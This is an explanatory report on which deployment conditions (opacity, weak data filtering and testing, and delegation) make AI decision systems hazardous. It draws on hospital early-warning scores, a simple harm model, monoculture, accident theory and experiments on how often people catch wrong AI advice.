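# Which deployment conditions make AI decision systems most hazardous in high-stakes use

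## The three conditions and how they can be studied

Decision systems are software whose output advises on, triggers or makes a decision about a person or a physical process. Hospitals use them to identify patients whose condition is worsening, banks to approve loans, employers to screen job applications, and police forces to estimate who is likely to reoffend. A decision is high-stakes when it can seriously affect someone's health, liberty, income or safety, or when it is hard to undo.

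How much harm an AI decision system does depends on both the software and the conditions under which an organisation uses it. Three such conditions are opacity, which is a given person's inability to find out how the system reaches its output; poor filtering and testing of the data and the model; and delegation, which is how much of a decision takes effect without a person judging the case first. The condition that does the most damage may differ from one use to another, so any ranking has to name the use it applies to. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a governance guide for companies, declines to rank the risks of automated decisions in general because a risk can be irrelevant in one setting and critical in another.

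### A hospital early-warning score

Nurses on a general ward record each patient's vital signs, such as breathing rate, pulse and blood pressure. An early-warning score combines these readings into one number, and if that number is above a set threshold, someone should come and check the patient. The simplest scores can be calculated without a computer. Hospitals across NHS England use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score. According to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, experts chose the inputs to NEWS2, which are all vital signs, and the score raises many false alarms.

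eCARTv5, which the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for use on hospital wards, is at the other end. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) trained the model on the records of 901,491 admissions to seven Illinois hospitals, meaning that a computer derived a mathematical rule from these past cases. The rule is a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the trees before it. It uses 97 inputs to score, from 0 to 100, the risk that a patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours.

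The score often raises false alarms and often misses deteriorations. At the lower of its two alarm thresholds, only 9.0% of the flagged readings came before a deterioration, and the score flagged only 51.8% of the readings that did. The error rate (e), the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, counts false alarms and misses together, which can mislead when the event is rare. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reports results for six scores on 362,926 hospital stays. Its figures imply that one of them, eCARTv5, was wrong about 3% of the time at its moderate threshold. A score that never raised an alarm would have been useless, but wrong only about 1% of the time.

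Error rate, catch rate and time to discovery together govern how much harm builds up. The catch rate (d) is the share of wrong outputs that a person or a check corrects before they take effect. For example, a nurse catches an error by calling for help for a worrying patient despite a wrongly low score. Automation bias lowers the catch rate because people tend to accept an automated output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system failed to flag. Some faults are systematic. If a laboratory changes its units and nobody adjusts the software, every later score may come out too low. The time to discovery (T) is how long such a fault runs before someone with the power to stop it recognises it. Human oversight refers to arrangements by which people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it.

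### Opacity: where it comes from and whom it affects

Jenna Burrell, a sociologist, separated three sources of opacity in a 2016 article on machine learning, and hospital scores supply an example of each.

- **Trade secrecy.** The Epic Deterioration Index comes with the patient-record software of Epic Systems, an American company, and recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. According to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, Epic has not made the details of its structure or training public.
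- **The reader's lack of expertise.** Churpek and colleagues published the full list of eCARTv5's inputs and described how they trained it. Few patients could do anything with that.
- **The complexity of the model.** The people who built eCARTv5 have every line of it, and they still call models of its type difficult to interpret.

The remedies therefore differ. If Epic published its index, the secrecy would end but any complexity would remain, and training nurses would reduce neither.

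How opaque a system is also depends on the person. The affected patient may not know that a score exists. The user, here a nurse or doctor, sees a number and perhaps an explanation, meaning information about why the system gave that particular output. An audit is a structured examination of a system or its records, against stated criteria, by someone other than its operators. Caetano and colleagues point out that auditors are used to asking staff why they made a decision, and have little to ask about when a system keeps no record of its reasons. The developer can see the whole model and may still not know why it gave a patient a score of 94. Interpretability covers the methods for finding out, either by building a model simple enough to read or by examining the internals of a more complex one. NEWS is interpretable in the first way because anyone can add up the score on paper.

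Edelson and colleagues found no consistent link between a system's opacity and its accuracy. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen reading from before a deterioration scores higher than a randomly chosen other reading, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The complex eCARTv5 reached 0.895, the hand-calculable NEWS 0.829, and the secret Epic index 0.808. Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART. The company benefits from both eCART's high score and Epic's low one, so an independent repeat would be worth having. Still, whatever the quality of Epic's model, its secrecy did harm by keeping hospitals from learning that a free paper score might do better.

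### Filtering data and testing models

Data filtering means removing or correcting wrong, irrelevant, mislabelled or harmful records before anyone trains or runs a model on them. Churpek and colleagues treated physiologically impossible readings as typing errors and blanked them. Where a reading was missing, they carried the patient's last value forward. They did this for only 24 hours with blood-gas and lactate results, because those change fast and doctors tend to order them only for patients who are already seriously ill. Each of these choices affects which patients set off an alarm.

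Filtering applies to the input records and testing to the outputs. People use "testing" for at least three different exercises, which give different assurances.

The weakest is a test on held-out data, which are records from the same source that the developers kept out of training. Churpek and colleagues used a version of this, called cross-validation, to tune their model. They split the Illinois data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated the process until each part had been used for testing. A good result means that the model has not merely memorised its cases, but it doesn't show how well the model would work in hospitals with different practices.

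External validation tests the model on people or sites that played no part in building it. eCARTv5 was tested this way at 21 hospitals in four other states. Its overall accuracy was 0.834, but it ranged from 0.807 to 0.872 across health systems, a gap that a test confined to Illinois would not have revealed. In the health system with the lowest accuracy, breathing-rate trends were missing more often, which suggests that staff recorded breathing less frequently. This may explain part of the gap, because the highest breathing rate of the past day is the model's most important input.

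The same team then ran the score live but did not compare outcomes for patients with and without it. For 162,335 admissions, they calculated scores in real time and again later from the stored record. Accuracy was 0.817 live and 0.825 from the archive. One likely reason is that staff later correct and backdate entries, which makes the archive cleaner than the data available to the software at the bedside. The difference is small, but no test on archived data alone can detect it. *P-WIN deployment*, an account of a similar alert system for children's intensive care, notes that evaluators rarely check how such systems perform in real time.

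A trial of the system with its users measures whether patients do better. An accurate score may not help them, as Churpek and colleagues acknowledge, because clinicians have to act on it, the action has to work, and the bad outcome has to be preventable. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 hospital units to see or not see a score derived from nurses' record-keeping. In units with the score, 181 patients died in 33,024 stays, compared with 265 in 27,869 stays in units without it, a 35.6% lower risk after adjustment. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter with the score, which may explain some of the reduction in deaths.

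A later trial found no such benefit. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, displayed risk trends for some beds on a heart ward and not for others. Over 10,422 visits, patients in the beds with displays did no better. The reason for the different results remains open. Nobody had to respond to the display in the later trial, but the CONCERN score was also just a coloured icon, and the hospitals using it left their rules for responding unchanged. The two trials used different scores on different wards, and in the later one clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, which Keim-Malpass and colleagues say undermined the randomisation.

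### The ladder of delegation

Delegation comes in degrees, and it helps to set them out as a ladder.

1. **Advice.** The system shows a score and a person decides what to do. In the hospital study described in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, each alert prompted an optional review, and clinicians reassessed or treated 1,409 of 2,906 flagged patients within a day. Those patients had about half as many cardiac arrests as the rest, which is weak evidence of benefit, because the clinicians' own response determined who was in which group.
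2. **A default that a person may override.** The system books the intensive-care review, and it goes ahead unless a doctor cancels it. Doing nothing now means agreeing.
3. **An automatic decision with appeal.** A bank's software refuses a loan and the customer can ask a person to look again. Errors take effect first, and correction reaches only those who complain.
4. **An agent that acts over many steps.** The system orders a blood test, reads the result, changes a dose and requests a bed, each step building on the one before. Someone who reviews only the end state sees the product of many choices that nobody judged.

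One system can operate at several levels of automation at once. An early-warning score gives staff advice when it raises an alarm, but when the score stays low, often nothing happens, and unless the nurses keep up their own watch, the decision to leave that patient alone is in effect automatic. Similarly, a recruitment tool that shows a manager twenty names and drops four hundred is giving advice about the twenty but in effect rejecting the others automatically.

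Some delegation also occurs below the bottom rung. Caetano and colleagues use "delegation" to describe how people specify an objective and supply the data, after which the system works out the rules. A hospital that treats eCARTv5 purely as advice has still left it to the system to determine what counts as a warning sign.

### Why a right to override does not show who decides

A system can be hard to place on the ladder because the person who officially has the final say may have it in name only. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, gives the example of Durham Constabulary in England. From 2017, the force used a tool called HART to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. According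 to the report, they frequently followed the tool, but it gives no figure for how often. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement.

People may go along with a system because they would have to answer for overriding it wrongly, whereas they would share responsibility for following it. Staff may also feel unqualified to dispute a calculation they cannot understand, which is one way opacity leads to delegation. Sometimes overseers lack the power to intervene. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

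Organisations can be mistaken about their own position on the ladder. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) talked to more than 30 employers about automated hiring between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of them were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement, which triggers extra legal safeguards. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), most had thought of their tools as decision support. The employers had volunteered, so the finding can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, though volunteers are probably not the worst offenders.

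Counting overrides also does not show whether officers are checking the outputs. An officer who accepts 98 outputs in 100 may be approving them without review, or may have judged every case and found 98 of them sound. Only the officer's response to wrong outputs can distinguish the two, and the catch rate measures that response. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the system is operating on its own and to design oversight accordingly.

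For agents, the question extends to people who never see a case. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a preprint from a security company, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) separate the powers to propose, approve, command and execute an action, and ask which parties could together make it happen. An administrator who can change a threshold or switch off a check may have more control over the decision than the person who signs the approval.

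### What each kind of evidence can show

A condition causes harm if there would have been less harm had that condition been different and everything else the same. Nobody observes both versions of events, and each kind of evidence compensates for this differently.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show about causes | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | What follows from stated assumptions, including how conditions would combine | Whether the assumptions hold in a real deployment |
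| Experiment | That changing one thing, with chance deciding who gets the change, alters the result | Whether the effect is as large with other staff, workloads and stakes |
| Observation of systems in use | How often errors and bad outcomes occur in real work; sometimes causes, where a cut-off or a staggered start gives a fair comparison | Which of several simultaneous changes made the difference |
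| Incident record | That a failure can happen, and by what route | How common it is, since nobody counts the uneventful uses or the unreported failures |
| Inquiry | Who knew what, and which safeguards failed, in one case | How often the same conditions pass without harm |

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, set the Epic index to page its emergency response teams automatically whenever a patient reached the top risk band. The death rate among high-risk patients then fell from 23.1% to 18.6% across 11 hospitals, according to *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, an announcement by Rutgers Health, one of the institutions that ran the study. But the hospitals had also trained their staff and changed their routines, and the researchers credit the combination of these changes and the alerts. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) had warned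 in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that before-and-after comparisons of such scores also pick up the effects of whatever else changed at the time.

A stronger design compares patients just above the alarm threshold with patients just below it, who should be nearly alike except for the alarm. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this design with 963 patients at one hospital. It estimates that alerts from the same Epic index reduced emergencies and intensive-care transfers by 10.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 20.1 points. This is better evidence of causation, but it applies to patients near the threshold and, again, measures the combined effect of the alert and the response routine.

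So a secret index that was less accurate than a paper score seems to have helped patients when hospitals built a good routine around it. We cannot tell from these studies how much more it would have helped if it had been open or better tested, because none of them varied the secrecy or the testing while keeping the routine the same.

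## How the conditions combine in theory

When studies do not vary one condition at a time, arithmetic can at least show how the conditions should add up. A simple model counts the wrong decisions that take effect before anyone discovers the fault behind them, and multiplies by what each one costs:

**H = N × e × (1 − d) × T × c**

H is the harm that builds up before discovery. N is the number of decisions a year, e the error rate, d the catch rate, and T the time to discovery in years. c is the average harm from a wrong decision that takes effect, measured in a unit that suits the case, such as money or days in custody.

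Poor data and poor testing raise e. Delegation raises N because software can process more cases than any staff could. It also lowers d because fewer people review a case before the decision takes effect. Opacity lowers d too, because reviewers find it hard to dispute reasons they cannot see. It also lengthens T because people outside the system struggle to tell a systematic fault from a run of bad luck.

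In an invented example, a benefits agency's software makes 100,000 decisions a year, and a data fault makes 4% of them wrong. Staff correct 10% of the wrong decisions, and the fault goes undiscovered for two years. Staff therefore correct 400 of the 4,000 errors each year, and 7,200 wrong decisions take effect over the two years.

| Change to the invented example | Wrong decisions that take effect |
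|---|---|
| None | 7,200 |
| Error rate falls from 4% to 1% | 1,800 |
| Catch rate rises from 10% to 60% | 3,200 |
| Time to discovery falls from two years to three months | 900 |
| All three | 100 |

Faster discovery has the largest effect here, but only because the example cuts T to an eighth, e to a quarter and the share of errors that slip through to just under half. The ranking depends on how much an organisation can change each term in practice, which can only be determined from evidence. If a parole tool's mistakes come to light only when someone reoffends years later, discovery within three months may not be possible.

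Even before its terms interact, the model leaves out scattered, unrelated errors, which have no moment of discovery and simply continue. H also does not subtract the mistakes that the staff whom the software replaced would have made, so a system with a large H can still be an improvement. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on institutions that must review a growing volume of AI output, replies that where errors are severe, people's tolerance depends on the absolute number of failures. If decisions triple while the error rate halves, errors rise by half. That reply is strong when nobody would otherwise have made the extra decisions, but weak when people would have made them anyway, with errors of their own.

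### Caught errors are also how organisations find faults

Naito uses almost the same expression for undetected errors and adds that institutions see only the errors their reviewers catch. A low catch rate therefore lets more errors through and makes the system look more accurate than it is. In the invented example, the agency sees 400 errors in 100,000 decisions, an apparent error rate of 0.4%, when the true rate is 4%.

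This makes T depend on d. Suppose the agency investigates only once its staff have corrected 800 errors, which takes two years in the example. Cutting the error rate to 1% would then not reduce the number of wrong decisions that take effect before discovery. Staff would correct only 100 errors a year, so the fault would run for eight years and 7,200 wrong decisions would still take effect. Raising the catch rate to 60% instead would bring the 800th correction after four months, when only 533 wrong decisions would have taken effect. The assumption is extreme, because complaints, audits and journalists also uncover faults. It is also better to have 7,200 errors spread over eight years than over two. But to the extent that an organisation relies on its own reviewers to notice a problem, a higher catch rate both stops more of the wrong decisions and shortens the time the fault runs.

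People who oversee a machine may never learn whether it outperforms them. In a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan, described by Qi and Wang (2026) in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, this can happen because the overseers' checking is biased and they explore too little.

Delegation can also lower d by increasing reviewers' workload. If checking every output properly would take more time than reviewers have, either some outputs go unchecked or all of them get a less thorough check. Naito cites research finding that when promotions cut the hours patent examiners were allotted for each application, they searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents that were less often valid. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. The problem is worst where anyone can submit work for review, as at a patent office.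 Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the hospital controls the caseload.

### Why reviewers catch fewer errors when errors are rare

If the error rate e and the catch rate d were independent, cutting e to 1% and raising d to 60% would leave 800 wrong decisions over the two years. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about people who supervise automated plants and aircraft, gives the classic reasons to doubt that they are independent. The paper cites experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source on which little happens. Operators stop monitoring equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

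If the catch rate d falls from 60% to 30% as errors become rare, 1,400 wrong decisions take effect, still far fewer than 7,200. Lost vigilance alone cannot cancel the benefit of the better software in this example. With a 1% error rate and no checking, 2,000 errors take effect, compared with 3,200 at a 4% error rate and a 60% catch rate. But if the catch rate had started at 90%, only 800 errors would have taken effect at the 4% error rate, so an agency that bought the better software and stopped checking would end up with more errors. How low catch rates fall in practice has to be determined by experiment.

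Reviewers may check less because they are inattentive, but checking less can also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which every further minute has the same chance of turning up an error not yet found. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, but 600 minutes to sort out later if it gets through. Checking then saves time overall only if more than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong, which is 5 divided by the 590 minutes saved by repairing an error early. Above that threshold, a reviewer who minimises total time lets errors through at a constant 0.85%. This reviewer checks for nearly eight minutes and catches 79% of errors when the error rate is 4%, but checks for under a minute and catches 15% when it is 1%. Better software therefore saves the reviewer time but does not make the people affected safer until the error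 rate drops below the threshold.

The constant rate depends on the assumed search pattern, and Lijo finds that it drifts under others. Still, the model shows another way opacity can cause harm. If reviewers needed 20 minutes to find an error because they could not see what the output was based on, the threshold would rise to 3.4%, and at an error rate of 4%, nearly all errors would go undetected.

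Poor testing also affects d, because reviewers who don't know the true error rate cannot decide how hard to look. In Lijo's model, if the true error rate is 4% but a reviewer believes it is a tenth of that, the reviewer does not check at all. Lijo tested this with an AI model reviewing drafts that each contained nine figures from company filings. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts instead of none. The experiment tested only one AI model and no people. Qi and Wang reach a similar theoretical conclusion about people. In their model, more capable AI improves joint performance as long as people judge it correctly, but people who overrate it can reduce their effort so much that a better system gives worse results over some range.

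Employers cannot easily use pay to keep people checking the software's decisions. According to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, a theoretical paper from 2026, if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final decisions, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the software improves. A careful reviewer and an idle one end up with nearly the same results, so the employer can barely tell them apart.

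Occasional visible errors may keep people alert. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". But Bainbridge thought deliberately making a computer fail more often would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it.

Reviewers also lose the skill they would need to spot an error. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the experience of operators who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would lack. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this loss, with people learning from the machine's failures and forgetting when they are not engaged. In the model, the rarer the failures, the more cases people must handle themselves to stay competent. The paper estimates that radiologists would have to handle more than nine in ten cases themselves, which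 would use up most of the time the software saves. This estimate depends on the model's rates of learning and forgetting.

### When every system makes the same mistake

Suppose 20 employers screen job applicants with software. The expected number of wrong rejections is the same whether they all use one model or each uses a different model of equal accuracy. But with one model, every employer rejects the same people, and being shut out of a whole job market harms a person far more than one rejection. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this concern in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

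Using different models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The more accurate the two models were, the more their errors coincided. The paper also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews its top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm screened applicants with a language model picked at random from a varied set, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% is not a count of errors.

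Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much of this agreement is a shared fault. When they accounted for some questions being harder than others, the excess correlation shrank sharply and in some cases reversed. The estimate also depended on which models they compared. An applicant whom every firm wrongly rejects is just as badly off whether the cause is a shared fault or a hard case. The cause still matters for the remedy, because switching to another supplier may fix a shared fault but does nothing for a hard case.

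The overlap also makes one AI system less useful as a check on another. Two checks that each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if they were independent, but only 60% if they always missed the same errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a simulated prediction market in which ten agents running the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

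### Harm that cannot be undone

In the formula, c is a fixed average, and harm ends when the error is discovered. A benefits agency that discovers it wrongly withheld money can repay it, but it can't reverse an eviction that followed. If a single error is intolerable, as in the use of lethal force, time to discovery hardly matters, because all the protection has to come before the first error. The ranking in the invented example, where T comes first, would then be reversed. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge concluded that the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

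Delegation can raise c as well as N. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) discusses AI agents that help run computer networks. It describes the main damage at low autonomy as wasted time and unsupported advice, and at high autonomy as unsafe changes and delayed reversal. The paper presents this as a qualitative rule, without measurements.

For agents that act over many steps, e needs rethinking. With a 1% chance of error at each step and no correction, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. Errors also spread. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes cases where the agent keeps and reuses a wrong result, where one error affects several later steps, and where restoring the system does not undo consequences outside it.

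### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

Every harm described so far started with an identifiable wrong output. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued that some accidents come instead from the way parts interact. His theory rests on two properties, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving no slack to absorb a failure.

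Perrow held that when a system is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sometimes combine and cascade before anyone understands them. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries hard to be safe and the cascade happens anyway. It excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima, which Perrow blames on management. Extra safeguards can increase the danger because they add parts that can interact. In 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted as a safety feature inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

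The theory predicts that opacity and delegation are especially dangerous together in decision systems, because opacity hides the interactions and delegation removes the pause in which a person could have stepped in. Several AI systems acting on one another's outputs would add complexity. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through scenarios of this kind, including one in which trading agents in an electricity market follow one another and make prices unstable. Because the scenarios are constructed, they show what could happen but not how likely it is.

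Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations run hazardous operations for long periods with very few accidents. They studied US air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and attributed their safety to technical expertise, constant attention to possible failure and a willingness to learn. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, 2009) reports that Perrow still considered normal accidents inevitable in such systems, whether or not organisations follow these practices.

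Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both sides. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the airspace into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes in time. Its record therefore can't show that good habits make a tightly coupled system safe. But Perrow's classification also predicts accidents poorly. He put aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet commercial flying has a very low accident rate, while mining, which he rated much lower, has always been dangerous. Perrow conceded that he might have judged some systems' coupling partly by how often they failed.

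Even accepting the criticism, complexity and coupling raise risk, and designers can usually reduce both. Perrow proposed building systems from separate modules so that a failure in one does not spread. A benefits agency could loosen the coupling by making its software wait a few weeks before stopping a payment. The software would still be as opaque and error-prone, but claimants would have time to object before they missed the rent.

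### Whether opacity and autonomy compound each other

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that autonomy compounds the risks of opacity. In their example, a system that flags possible threats for security services flags an unarmed person, for reasons its users could not have predicted. If a human decides how to respond, they can look at the video, see that there is no weapon and do nothing. If the system is part of an autonomous weapon, it may attack, possibly out of range of anyone who could call it off. Opacity also keeps users from guarding against such errors, since they don't know which situations to exclude.

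Much of this compounding is ordinary multiplication. Suppose opacity doubles the number of unforeseen errors from 100 to 200. If a reviewer catches 90% of them, the number that take effect rises from 10 to 20. Without a reviewer, it rises from 100 to 200. Opacity doubles the harm in both cases, but it adds ten times as many errors when there is no reviewer.

The example also depends on the video, which gives the reviewer independent evidence of whether the person is armed. The reviewer can therefore catch the error without understanding the system. A caseworker who sees only a fraud score has no such evidence, so opacity could defeat the review even though a human formally decides. Wood and Rebera think trained human judgement can contain many of the risks. They do not conclude that opacity should bar a system from high-stakes use, a question on which others disagree.

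Opacity and delegation overlap in one respect instead of compounding. Opacity lowers the catch rate by making a reviewer's work harder, so it has no further effect on that rate once an organisation has removed the reviewer. Explaining each output to staff would then prevent nothing. A record that lets an auditor or a claimant's lawyer find the fault would still help, because the time to discovery depends on people like them when nobody looks at individual cases.

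## Experiments in which people are given wrong advice

Researchers can measure the catch rate by showing people a decision system's outputs, some of them wrong, and counting how often people reject the wrong ones. In the experiments so far, people have rejected from about 20% to more than 80% of wrong outputs. Much of that variation probably comes from how easy the errors were to spot, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

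### Wrong suggestions and missed cancers in mammography

The lowest catch rates come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram had a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

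When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all experience levels chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. This compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms given wrong suggestions if they had seen no suggestion.

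A system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. In cases the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with errors. But it supports the worry that staff may stop looking for themselves when an early-warning score stays low.

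### Nurses with misleading risk predictions

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*) tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses on ten past intensive-care cases. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, and did well if they rated the patients who turned out to be emergencies higher than the others. They worked with no AI, with a predicted percentage risk, with AI notes highlighting the relevant vital signs, or with both the prediction and the notes.

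The researchers' own account, AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% would mean that participants no longer distinguished emergencies from other patients at all, and a larger fall would mean that they worried more about the patients who were not emergencies. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

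The algorithm did badly on some cases that the nurses found easy on their own, so in principle the nurses and the algorithm could have made up for each other's errors. But many nurses followed the misleading predictions on those easy cases too, even though they had the patients' vital signs in front of them. This weakens the hope, raised by Wood and Rebera's example of the security video, that a reviewer with independent evidence can catch an error without understanding the system.

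The study by Morey and colleagues also suggests a cause other than the one in Lijo's model, where reviewers check less because checking isn't worth the effort. Participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. The researchers conclude that the prediction changed how the nurses thought about the patient, and that the nurses were neither lazy nor knowingly leaving the decision to the AI. If so, telling staff to try harder would not help much.

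### Doctors who stopped most of the unsafe advice

Intensive-care doctors did far better in a simulation by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Thirty-eight physicians worked in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. They treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation that the researchers had invented. They could then change their doses, and they said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

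Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, meaning they called for far too much or far too little of one or both treatments. The physicians stopped the unsafe recommendations in 83% of cases. The figure rises to 92% if it includes the remaining cases in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably also have stopped the recommendation.

Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch than those in the mammography study. The physicians had already committed to a dose of their own, so an extreme recommendation stood out. They had no time limit, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system on patients under live conditions. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that by planting only extreme errors they may have overestimated how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. The physicians may just have noticed that the recommended dose was far from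 their own, and the eye-tracking data fit this explanation. After an unsafe recommendation, they looked longer at the AI's screen but spent no more time on its explanations, and they did not go back to the chart or the monitor.

The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which matters when unsafe ones are rare. If 1% of 10,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop 83 unsafe recommendations and 2,871 safe ones. Many of the needless stops would do little harm, because the patient would get the doctor's own dose instead, and experts disagree about the right dose in sepsis. But a ward that planned its staffing using only the 83% rate for unsafe recommendations would greatly underestimate how many recommendations its doctors would stop.

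### Errors that people would have made anyway

To tell whether a machine's wrong advice misled people, researchers need to know what those people would have answered without it, since they might have made the same mistake anyway.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases the researchers had chosen because they were hard. In a random selection of the consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it produced suggestions but the doctor could not see them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestions, and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

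Taken at face value, the figures suggest that about 70% of the matching errors would have happened without the display. The display may not have caused the other 30% or so either, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Some of the errors in the mammography figures might also have happened without the wrong advice, if the planted mistakes fell on difficult images. Overall, the doctors did better with the assistant, including the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The company that makes the assistant provided it for the study and is among the authors' affiliations.

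*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathologists using a real model that made its own mistakes. The pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then did it again two weeks later with the model's estimate on screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test.

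In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the model to the wrong side of the cut-off. The 560 include estimates where the model was right, so the 7% is not the rate at which experts followed wrong advice. In another 29 cases the model moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one, so judged by the cut-off, following the model did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' average error in estimating the percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points with the model's help, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had only ten seconds per image. Whether the advice helped therefore depends on whether the patient's treatment is decided by the exact percentage or by the cut-off.

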